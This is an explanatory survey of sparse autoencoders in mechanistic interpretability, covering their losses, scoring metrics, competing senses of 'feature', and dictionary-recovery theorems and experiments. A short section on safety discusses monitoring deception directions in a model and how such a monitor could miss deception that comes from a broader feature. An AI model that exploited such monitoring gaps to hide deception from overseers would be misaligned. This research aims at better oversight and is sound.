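# Whether sparse autoencoder latents are the model's features or artifacts of the dictionary

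## How a sparse autoencoder works and how it is scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a long, learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs, train SAEs on language models because these directions are often easier to describe than the model's neurons. One direction may be active almost only on Arabic text, and another on legal terms. Researchers disagree about whether the directions are units of the model or by-products of the SAE's training. Much of the disagreement depends on what that training rewards and what the usual scores measure.

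### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector of numbers called an activation. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers are connected by the residual stream, a vector for each token that every layer takes as input and adds its output to. Many SAEs work on the residual stream, while others work on activations inside a layer, such as those of its neurons.

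Many neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers call these neurons polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A researcher who sees that such a neuron is active learns little about what the model is processing.

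One proposed cause is superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions. A layer with 512 dimensions can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. If the model stores more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and activity in one feature then looks faintly like activity in another. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) explains that this interference is tolerable only when features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few tokens, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

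This idea rests on the linear representation hypothesis. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, summarise it as the claim that models encode human-interpretable concepts in linear combinations of neurons, so a concept corresponds to a direction rather than a single neuron. Neither idea has been shown to be correct, and Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, list this among the field's open problems.

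### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If the two hypotheses hold, each activation is a sum of a few feature directions, and the task is to recover those directions from the activations alone. This is the mathematical problem of sparse dictionary learning. An SAE attacks it with two linear maps and a threshold. The first map, the encoder, turns an activation x into a list z of latent activities:

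z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Here E is a matrix with one row for each latent, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a decoder direction, which is a vector of length 1. The dictionary size, m, is normally several times the number of dimensions in x. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained dictionaries of up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations (*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025).

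A latent is one entry in the SAE's dictionary. It consists of the encoder weights that determine when it is active and the direction it adds when it is. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. Many papers call latents "features", but this term assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether the SAE's latents are features of the model being studied.

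Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the offsets so as to reduce a loss, averaged over a very large number of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent activities multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The decoder directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by halving every activity and doubling every direction, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Neither term depends on how the model's later layers use x.

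For example, let the activation be x = (3, 2) and let the dictionary hold the directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (−0.6, 0.8). Let the rows of E equal these directions, with b = 0 and c = (−1.5, −1, 0). The encoder gives 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 for the first latent, 3.4 − 1 = 2.4 for the second and −0.2 for the third, which ReLU sets to zero. The decoder combines the two active latents to give 1.5 × (1, 0) + 2.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.94, 1.92). This differs from the activation by (0.06, 0.08), so the squared error is 0.0036 + 0.0064 = 0.01. With λ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 × (1.5 + 2.4) = 0.78 and the loss is 0.79.

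The activities (1.5, 2.5, 0) reconstruct (3, 2) exactly, but their penalty is 0.80, so they have a higher loss than the inexact answer. Gao and colleagues describe this bias when they write that the L1 penalty shrinks all positive activities toward zero. A second exact reconstruction, (4.5, 0, 2.5), uses a different pair of directions and has a penalty of 1.40. Both exact answers have two active latents and no reconstruction error, so only the penalty distinguishes them for this one activation. A real SAE must fit a single dictionary to millions or billions of activations, which greatly narrows the choice.

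### Four ways of keeping the code sparse

The loss above belongs to the original ReLU design, in which the L1 penalty pushes weak latent activities down until ReLU cuts them off. Later designs differ mainly in how they decide which latents stay active:

- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latent activities for each token and sets the rest to zero, so that it needs no L1 penalty.
- A BatchTopK SAE keeps the k × B largest activities across a batch of B tokens, which lets one token have more active latents than another while the average stays at k.
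- A JumpReLU SAE has a learned threshold below which it sets activities to zero, and its loss penalises the number of active latents instead of their sum.

Some designs also change the dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE, for example, nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, so that the first latents have to capture general patterns before later ones add detail. Any design can have dead latents, which stop activating entirely. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest SAE with them.

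### Sparsity and reconstruction

The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per token. In the example above, L0 is 2. For SAEs on language models, it usually ranges from 20 to 200, according to *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that scores SAEs on eight measures.

Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the SAE's total squared error to the total squared error of guessing the average activation for every token. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than guessing the average.

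Errors of the same size can do very different amounts of damage to the model's predictions, so researchers also measure loss recovered. They run the model with the reconstruction x̂ in place of x and record H*, its loss at predicting the next token. They then compare H* with the loss H of the untouched model and the loss H₀ that results from replacing x with zeros:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

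If the untouched model has a loss of 3.0, the model with zeros 12.0 and the model with reconstructions 3.2, the score is 8.8/9, or about 98%. This overstates the quality of the reconstructions, because putting zeros into the residual stream damages the model so badly that nearly any other replacement gives a lower loss. The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2%, but running GPT-4 on its reconstructions raised the language-modelling loss to that expected of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

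### Automated interpretability scores

A dictionary with many thousands of latents is too large for people to read through, so researchers use language models to describe the latents and check the descriptions. In the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, an explainer model sees 40 short excerpts in which a latent is active, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description. A scorer model receives the description and a mix of new excerpts, and predicts where the latent is active. The automated interpretability score is the scorer's success rate.

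The test has two common forms. In detection scoring, the scorer predicts whether a whole excerpt activates the latent. In fuzzing scoring, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer predicts whether they are the tokens that activate the latent. For example, if the description is "words related to American football positions", an excerpt with "tight end" marked is correct, while one with "about" and "men" marked is wrong, even if it comes from an article on football. In simulation scoring, an older method, the scorer predicts the strength of the latent's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. This costs several times as much as detection or fuzzing.

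With equal numbers of positive and negative excerpts, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. For an SAE on the language model Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues report a median of 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, against 0.51 for descriptions assigned at random. Fuzzing scores also correlate moderately with human ratings of the descriptions (rank correlation 0.69). Some studies report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the scorer ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing again gives 0.5.

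Fuzzing and detection scores can disagree sharply. One latent, with the vague description "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The description picked out the right kind of word but not the right kind of passage. The score also depends on the explainer as much as on the latent. A latent for "buffer" and related words scored 0.80 on fuzzing when the explainer had seen only the strongest examples, and 0.95 when it had seen examples of all strengths. A latent about food showed the reverse, scoring 0.89 with the strongest examples and 0.57 with the full range. For this reason, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) calls such scores an indirect measurement of interpretability. A low score may come from a bad description of a coherent latent, and a high score shows that someone can predict when the latent is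 active, but not what role, if any, its direction has in the model.

### Comparing directions and counting tokens

To compare two latents, from the same SAE or from different ones, researchers usually take the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. For vectors of length 1, this is the sum of the products of their coordinates. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the example above, d₁ and d₂ have a similarity of 0.6, which is unremarkable in two dimensions. But in the 512-dimensional residual stream of a small model such as Pythia-70M, the similarity of two random directions typically differs from 0 by only about 0.04, so 0.6 would be strong evidence of a connection.

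Mean maximum cosine similarity extends the comparison to whole dictionaries. It is the average, over all directions in the first dictionary, of each direction's highest cosine similarity to any direction in the second. If the second dictionary contains (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), the highest similarities for d₁, d₂ and d₃ are 1, 0.96 and 0.8, and the average is 0.92. Several latents can share the same best match. A stricter variant pairs the latents one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity.

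Token entropy measures how many different tokens a latent's activity is spread over. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, take the excerpts on which a latent is most active and add up its activity separately for each distinct token. Dividing by the total gives each token t a share p(t), and the entropy is

−Σ p(t) ln p(t)

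A latent that is active on a single token, such as "the", has an entropy of zero. An even spread over four tokens gives ln 4, or about 1.39, and a split of three quarters to one quarter between two tokens gives 0.56. Heap and colleagues use entropy as a rough guide to how abstract a latent is, but warn that it does not measure abstractness directly. A latent for a broad topic has high entropy, but so does one that is active on unrelated tokens for no discernible reason.

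### No known features to compare with

Cunningham and colleagues assumed that every activation is a sparse sum of unknown vectors, the network's true features, and wanted a dictionary with a close match for each. Because these vectors are unknown, the loss can't measure how well the dictionary matches them, so it measures sparsity and reconstruction error instead. A dictionary can do perfectly on both without revealing anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large SAE with one active latent per token could cover the activation space with directions and reconstruct every activation exactly, yet have no structure.

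Tests with labelled data only partly fill the gap. Karvonen and colleagues use sparse probing, which checks whether one or a few latents are enough to classify texts by a concept such as sentiment. But people chose these labels to describe texts, and the model may have no single unit for a category that people find natural. Most latents in a dictionary also correspond to no labelled category.

A score can be very repeatable without showing whether an SAE's latents are the model's features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the SAEBench measures five times on the same SAE and found that the automated interpretability score hardly varied, with a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. Chanin notes that an arbitrary function of the latents could be just as steady. The direct check would be to match decoder directions with the true feature directions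 by cosine similarity. Researchers can do this on synthetic activations, which they build from chosen directions, but not on a language model, because nobody has a list of its true features.

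## What it would mean for a latent to be a feature of the model

Researchers use "feature" to mean at least four things: a variable that shapes the data, a direction that a network computes with, a member of a unique list of basic units, and a description that people find useful. A latent can be a feature in one sense but not another, so two researchers may agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether SAEs find features.

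### Four senses of "feature"

A data variable is a property that differs between texts and influences which words appear, such as whether a passage is about dogs. A network's activations depend on its input, so they reflect many such variables, including some that the network never uses. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) describe a model that computes a function of two numbers, x and y. Every pair (x, y) in the data lies on a complicated curve, but the model's computation doesn't use this relationship. A researcher who studied the activations would find the curve and might wrongly conclude that the model had learned it.

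A computational direction is one that the network's weights write and read. A layer writes a direction when it adds a multiple of that vector to the activation. A later layer reads the direction when its output depends on how far the activation extends along it. In a post from Apollo Research, Chughtai and Bushnaq distinguish such "features of the model" from "features of the activations". They propose defining features of the activations as the units that describe the activations in the fewest bits, and features of the model as the units that give the simplest causal graph of the whole network.

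They illustrate the difference with a layer of ten neurons that takes a number x and has to output x². Each neuron computes ReLU(ax + b) with its own a and b, and the output is a weighted sum of the ten results. The output weights define one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space, and activity perpendicular to it doesn't affect the output. An SAE trained only on the activations gets no information about those weights, so nothing in its training specifically favors finding that direction.

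Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give the strictest sense in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no different set would do equally well), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They report a latent for "Einstein" that divides into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", and so is not atomic.

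An atomic unit may also span more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-dimensional feature as irreducible if it does not decompose into lower-dimensional features that are independent or never occur together. In GPT-2, one cluster of latents represents the names of the weekdays in a cycle. If the cycle is the real unit, a latent for Tuesday captures only part of it, even if that latent has a clear description.

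In the fourth and least demanding sense, a latent is a useful description if it helps people predict or change what a model does, whatever the model's own units may be. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, comes close to this sense when it defines features as manipulable internal objects associated with concepts of interest. This definition does not require the list of features to be unique.

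### A latent for greyhounds

Suppose an SAE has a latent that activates on text about greyhounds. Such text differs from other text, so the latent matches a variable in the data. It is also a useful description, because a person can search for greyhound passages with it.

Whether the latent is a computational direction depends on the network's weights. In one possible network, the activation for a greyhound is the sum of three perpendicular directions of equal length, for dogs, racing and thinness, and a different later circuit reads each one. The latent's decoder direction is then the sum of the three divided by √3, and it has a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with each. No part of the weights is specific to greyhounds. But if a researcher adds the decoder direction to an activation, each of the three circuits receives 58% of the added amount, and the model's output may well shift toward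 greyhounds. Successful steering is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a latent is a computational direction. The difficulty of telling a feature of the model from another direction with a high cosine similarity to it also comes up in the discussion under Chughtai and Bushnaq's post.

In a second possible network, a later layer responds specifically to the combination of all three directions, perhaps to retrieve facts about greyhounds. The greyhound latent is then a computational direction, but it isn't atomic, because it can be split into directions for dogs, racing and thinness. If other circuits use the racing direction by itself, the same activations have two correct decompositions, one for each group of circuits. So even a network that computes entirely with directions can lack a unique list of them.

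A latent could also track a variable that the model uses and still seem uninterpretable. Lewis Smith, in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), considers a variable that counts the steps of some internal procedure, like a loop counter in a program. The computation would depend on this variable, but nothing in the input or output would correspond to it. A latent that captured it exactly would probably receive a poor automated interpretability score, because its activity would follow no pattern that a reader could see in the text.

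### What a latent can be an artifact of

Calling a latent an artifact can also mean several things, depending on the supposed cause. A latent is an artifact of the seed if it appears in one SAE but has no counterpart in another that differs only in its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found this for most latents when they compared two SAEs on a small language model. This result is evidence against uniqueness, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the latents are computational directions, since each run might find a different subset of the many directions the model uses.

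Dictionary size and sparsity can together produce artifacts. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary of six latents can have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square needs two active latents. A dictionary of nine can have one for each combination, so a blue square needs only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations, even though the network has six features. An SAE limited to one active latent per token could not use the six-latent code.

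Chughtai and Bushnaq point out that sparsity favours separate latents for single items over latents for combinations when several items from each group are active at once. With three colours and three shapes active together, for example, there are nine active combinations but only six active single items. Neither case settles what the model does, because its later layers may use the combinations or the single items, regardless of which is sparser.

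A latent is an artifact of the training text if it exists because a pattern is common in the text used to train the SAE. Stefan Heimersheim describes such a case in *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* (2024). A language model is trained on a corpus without Wikipedia, and researchers then train an SAE on the model's activations for text that includes Wikipedia. Heimersheim expects the SAE to find latents for Wikipedia's citation syntax or its neutral style, even though neither was in the model's training data and the model has no dedicated direction for them. He does not object if an SAE misses a real feature because its training text lacks the concept. Training the SAE on the model's own corpus would not solve the problem, because a model does not necessarily use every concept that is common in its training data.

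The last kind of artifact arises in scoring. A latent's description may score well only because the method gives good scores to almost anything, or because the description is broad enough to fit unrelated latents. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, lists checks for both problems. They include testing whether a description also fits other latents, and randomising parts of the SAE or the weights of the language model. Randomising the SAE and randomising the language model test different sources of apparent interpretability.

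### Who holds which view

The hope that SAEs would find canonical units goes back to Bricken and colleagues, who conjectured that there is an idealised set of "true features" that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary could be of any size. A smaller dictionary would summarise those features with less specific latents, so researchers would not need to know the correct number of features in advance. Gao and colleagues' example of an infinitely large SAE shows that the conjecture can't hold for every very large dictionary. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models consist of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. But they found similar latents in two separately trained transformers, and took this as a sign that features have some existence beyond a single model.

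Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind when he wrote his essay, questions the assumptions behind this hope. He accepts a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which networks represent some or many features as directions. In the strong version, they represent all or nearly all features this way. SAE researchers often also assume that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. Smith calls the strong version combined with this assumption the strong feature hypothesis. If it is true, a large enough catalogue of directions would completely describe the model.

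Smith objects that there is no obvious point at which to stop dividing concepts into simpler ones. "Dog" may be a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and it is unclear whether "greyhound" should count as a separate feature or a variation of "dog". He also argues that a system can know something without storing it anywhere in particular. His example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. If it prefers one move to another because of a search 200 moves deep, there may be no internal variable that holds the reason. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model, so the example shows only that knowledge can take this form. In the comments, he adds that the strong versions of the hypothesis predict a fixed set of features to which a wide enough or well-tuned SAE should converge. He knew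 of no evidence for this at the time, even in toy models.

Heimersheim wants model features to be a property of the weights that someone could recognise without the full dataset, though he does not ask for a complete list of them. He proposes a test in which someone is given five decoder directions from a real SAE and five made-up directions with similar properties, and has to tell which are real by examining the model, with at most an individual prompt to help. This is possible in toy models of superposition, which are small networks whose only task is to compress features, because their weights visibly line up with the feature directions. Heimersheim was worried, though not confident, that the latents of SAEs on language models would fail this test.

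Some defenders of SAEs reject this standard. One reader who commented on Chughtai and Bushnaq's post argued that a model does not think in human concepts at all, and that interpretability translates its workings into ours. On this view it matters little whether the model uses "red" and "square" or "red square", because anyone who wants the effect of redness on a later layer can add up the effects of "red square" and "red circle". Chughtai and Bushnaq replied that the same argument would justify studying individual neurons, which represent the activations perfectly. For them, the whole purpose of a decomposition is to work out the model's features from its later computations. The reader answered that knowing which human concepts a model represents would still be a great advance, even without the exact structure. This defence supports SAEs as useful descriptions if their latents are understandable,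 which the same reader often doubted, but it does not refute Chughtai and Bushnaq's claim about computational directions.

Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and they advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose likewise regard an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than an exhaustive list of what the model uses. They suggest that researchers look for useful ways to divide activations into categories, which can then be divided further. Their evidence on seeds concerns the list as a whole, so many individual latents could still match directions that the model uses.

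More recent work has mostly moved toward claims about particular latents or particular uses. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that latents active on more than 10%, or even 50%, of tokens reflect meaningful computation. Researchers had suspected that these latents were training artifacts, since features are supposed to be sparse. The paper's taxonomy includes latents that track a token's position in the text. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defend SAEs as tools. Responding to SAEs' poor results on AxBench, a benchmark for steering a model's output, they report that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Neither claim requires the dictionary to be unique or complete.

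By the end of 2025, Smith had reviewed his own essay and concluded that its title should have called the strong feature hypothesis wrong. He now thinks one objection was probably always fatal to the idea that each feature has a human meaning. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something must still explain how the feature gets that meaning. He finds it more defensible to say that directions are the model's main internal format, whatever they mean, but he remains sceptical of this too. He thinks belief in the strong hypothesis has declined and that SAEs are valuable as approximate tools for exploration.

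### What a complete list would allow

The strict sense matters for safety because researchers hoped to use a full list of a model's features. Paulo and Belrose trace this hope to earlier proposals, in which listing every feature might let researchers check that "a model will never lie". To support that claim, researchers would have to list every unit that could contribute to lying and show that none does so, alone or in combination. The argument would be incomplete if they missed one unit, or if some behaviour did not pass through an explicit representation, as with AlphaZero's preference for a move.

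A partial description of a model can still show that a mechanism exists. If researchers find a direction that the model uses when it deceives someone, they have shown that it contains a mechanism for deception, and they may be able to monitor it. But failing to find a latent for deception in a partial dictionary would not show that the model is honest. Smith describes this as the difference between existence proofs and exhaustive guarantees.

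Even for monitoring, a good description of a latent is not enough. Heimersheim imagines an SAE trained on a model that plays the strategy games *Civilization* and *Risk*. One SAE latent is active on strategic deception, but the model has no separate feature for it. The deception comes from a broader feature for power dynamics, and the examples in those two games happen to cluster in one direction. A monitor built on the latent would work on the games but could miss deception elsewhere that comes from the same broader feature.

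### Tests for each sense

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* shows why one test cannot cover every sense. A latent may predict the sentiment of a text, help researchers steer sentiment, or encode the model's own decision about sentiment, and each claim needs its own evidence. The main tests of SAEs relate to the four senses as follows.

| Test | What it checks | Sense it bears on |
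|---|---|---|
| Recoverability | Whether the activations admit only one sparse dictionary, and whether training finds it | Data variable; canonical unit (unique) |
| Agreement across seeds | Whether SAEs with different starting weights find the same latents | Canonical unit (unique) |
| Stability across dictionary sizes | Whether larger dictionaries add, divide or combine latents | Canonical unit (complete and atomic) |
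| Correct sparsity level | Whether some L0 lets each latent match one underlying direction | Data variable; canonical unit (atomic) |
| Comparison with random transformers | Whether latents score better on a trained model than on one with random weights | Computational direction; validity of the scores |
| Comparison with partly random SAEs | Whether a fully trained SAE does better than one with frozen random parts | Useful description; validity of the scores |
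| Independence from surface statistics | Whether a latent tracks more than the current token or simple patterns in the text | Computational direction, as opposed to a mere data variable |
| Role in the computation | Whether later layers read the direction, and whether changing it changes the output | Computational direction |

A latent can pass some tests and fail others. In the example of colours and shapes, every SAE with nine latents might learn "blue square", whatever its seed, and adding that direction to an activation might change the output as expected. The latent would pass the seed test and a simple steering test, yet a dictionary of six latents would show that it is not atomic. Conversely, a direction that the model uses might appear in only one of several runs and so fail the seed test.

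## Whether the true dictionary can be recovered at all

Suppose an SAE reconstructs a model's activations well while using few latents at a time. Researchers would like to conclude that its decoder directions are the directions that make up the activations. This inference needs four premises:

1. Every activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list, each multiplied by some amount.
2. Only one such list fits the activations.
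3. The SAE's training loss is lowest when its decoder directions match that list.
4. Training reaches this lowest loss, or comes close to it.

If any of the four conditions fails, an SAE can score well and still have the wrong directions. Even if all four hold, the recovered dictionary describes the activations, and the model's later layers may compute with other directions. Researchers in signal processing and neuroscience studied the same problem, dictionary learning, long before anyone applied it to language models.

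### When only one dictionary fits

One activation is never enough to identify the dictionary. The vector (3, 2) in the earlier example had two exact reconstructions, each with two active latents. Many activations narrow the choice because the same directions have to reconstruct all of them.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove conditions under which the dictionary is unique. They assume each activation is exactly y = Aa, where the columns of A are m unknown directions in n dimensions and at most k entries of a are nonzero. The dictionary is unique if every set of m directions that reproduces the data, with at most k active for each activation, matches the columns of A apart from order and scaling, which no data could determine.

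The main requirement for recovery is the spark condition, under which two different codes with at most k active entries never produce the same activation. This holds when any 2k of the dictionary's directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others. For example, take five directions in four dimensions, any four of them linearly independent, with two active at a time. Each pair of directions spans a plane, so the data lie on ten planes. Two of these planes cross along a line if they share a direction, and otherwise meet only at zero. Someone who had found the ten planes could therefore identify the five directions from the lines where they cross.

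When the conditions hold, any method that reconstructs the data exactly with k-sparse codes must have found the original dictionary. Researchers want to make this inference about SAEs, but it requires exact reconstruction and a great deal of data. The proof uses several samples from every possible set of k active features, and (k + 1) × C(m, k) random samples are enough, where m is the number of features and C(m, k) is the number of such sets. For 3,200 features with 20 active, that is about 10⁵³ activations. Fewer may well be enough in practice, but the theorem gives no guarantee for the millions or billions used to train an SAE.

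*Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) shows that far less data, on the order of n log n samples, is enough when there are exactly n features in n dimensions. It assumes that features become active independently and at random, and that there is no noise. The proof considers linear readouts, which are weighted sums of an activation's coordinates. A readout that isolates one feature is zero whenever that feature is inactive. A readout that mixes two features is usually nonzero when either is active, so it is zero less often. The readouts that are zero most often therefore identify the features.

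This argument fails under superposition, the case SAEs were designed for. When there are more features than dimensions, the directions of the other features normally span the whole space, so any linear readout of one feature also responds to at least one other.

### Why the search is hard

Even a unique dictionary may be very hard to find. *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* (Tillmann, 2014) proves that finding the dictionary that represents a dataset as sparsely as possible is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Even getting within a large factor of the best sparsity is hard. *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation* (Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo, 2015) also proves NP-hardness.

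These results cover the worst case, and some kinds of data can be much easier. Spielman and colleagues turn their uniqueness argument into an efficient algorithm that provably works if the number of active features per sample is at most on the order of √n. They also show that algorithms of this style fail at a slightly higher number, on the order of √(n log n).

SAE training has no comparable general guarantee. It adjusts the directions and the activities together, and the loss can have local minima, where every small change increases the loss even though a better dictionary exists. An SAE also has to choose its active latents in one step, with a linear map and a threshold, while the uniqueness theorems don't restrict how the code is computed.

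### Guarantees for SAEs

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove results about SAEs themselves. They allow more features than dimensions and do not assume that the number of features is known. They show that data meeting their conditions have a smallest dictionary, and that any other dictionary meeting the conditions either nearly matches it or splits some of its directions into parts. The uniqueness therefore applies only to the smallest dictionary, and a larger one can fit the same data.

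The conditions are strict. The number of active features must stay constant as the total number n grows, and the directions must be nearly perpendicular. Features must also rarely occur together. Among activations that contain one feature, the share that also contain any given other feature must be far below 1/√n. With 16,384 features, 1/√n is 1/128, or about 0.8%. If a model's dog feature is active whenever its greyhound feature is, the share for that pair is 100%, which breaks the condition. A common feature that is active on 5% of tokens, independently of the rest, also breaks it, because it accompanies every other feature 5% of the time.

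The co-occurrence limit matters in practice as well as in the proof. Chen and colleagues simulated 256 features in 48 dimensions, with three active at a time. The share of features their SAE recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6%.

They also prove that a training method called bias adaptation finds the features. It adjusts each latent's threshold so that the latent is active at a chosen rate. The proof covers a simplified version with random feature directions, fixed thresholds and latents that do not influence one another during training. If the SAE is wide enough, every feature has some latent whose random starting direction is closer to that feature's direction than to any other's. Training then brings the two directions closer until they almost coincide.

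The theorem requires an SAE with roughly n × (1/p)ˢ latents to recover n features, where s is the number of equally strong features active at a time and p is the share of the data on which each latent is active. For 384 features and p = 1%, this is 384 million latents if s = 3 and 384 × 10⁴⁰ if s = 20. In simulations, Chen and colleagues succeeded with far fewer, such as 1,024 latents for 384 features. They attribute the gap to interaction between latents, which their proof leaves out. Once one latent has learned a feature, that feature disappears from the reconstruction error, so other latents can learn something else. The theorem therefore shows that recovery is possible in principle but does not describe how standard SAEs learn.

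Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, examine whether the true directions minimise the loss. Their SAE uses the same weights in the encoder and the decoder, with no offsets and no sparsity penalty. In one of their examples, three features share two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If their activities are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with exactly the right directions reconstructs this activation perfectly, but it gives the activities as 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The true directions do minimise the loss here, but the SAE understates the strongest feature and misses the third because the second and third features have mostly cancelled out in its input.

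The problem disappears when features are so sparse that two are almost never active at once. Cui and colleagues prove that in this limit the true directions minimise the loss and the SAE recovers the activities exactly. The solution is unique if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features. A larger SAE can have other solutions. For example, four latents with the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) perfectly reconstruct any activation in two dimensions, whatever features produced it.

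Their proof also assumes that all features are at least 90 degrees apart. At most 2n features can satisfy this in n dimensions, but SAE dictionaries often have 32 times as many latents as dimensions, typically with dozens active per token. For less sparse data, Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the loss to dimensions that mix more features, and report that this makes latents more interpretable.

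### Which assumptions real activations may break

Language models may not meet the assumptions of these theorems, for several reasons. GPT-2 represents the days of the week in a circle, which suggests that some features span more than one direction, and features that share a low-dimensional subspace would not be nearly perpendicular. Latents that track a token's position can be active on more than half of all tokens, so some real features may not be sparse. Many concepts imply others, as "greyhound" implies "dog", which violates the limits on co-occurrence. Hillar and Sommer compare only dictionaries of the same size, but nobody knows how many features a model has. Even the largest SAEs have some reconstruction error, so the guarantee for exact reconstruction never applies.

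The theorems give sufficient conditions for recovery, so an SAE may still recover the true dictionary from real activations that don't meet them. Experiments on synthetic activations can test whether SAEs succeed outside those conditions.

### Early success on synthetic data

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge ran an early test in 2022, described in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They drew twice as many random feature directions as there were dimensions and built activations from sparse sums of them. Some features were more frequent than others, and some tended to occur together. They then trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and matched each true feature to the most similar decoder direction.

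The SAEs recovered the features almost completely, which slightly surprised the researchers. They did so with penalties from about 0.03 to 0.3 and dictionaries one to eight times the size of the true one, although larger dictionaries needed larger penalties. When the penalty was too small, the SAEs had a low reconstruction error but recovered the features poorly. Good reconstruction was therefore an unreliable sign of recovery even in this fairly easy setting.

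### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the test much harder by using 32 times as many features as dimensions. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and activated each feature independently, with 20 active on average. They gave every SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true values.

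In the first version, all features were equally frequent. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a decoder direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features.

In the second version, the probability that a feature was active ranged from about 3 in a million for the rarest to 6% for the most common. All four designs reached an explained variance of 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them frequent ones. Matryoshka SAEs found a few more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common.

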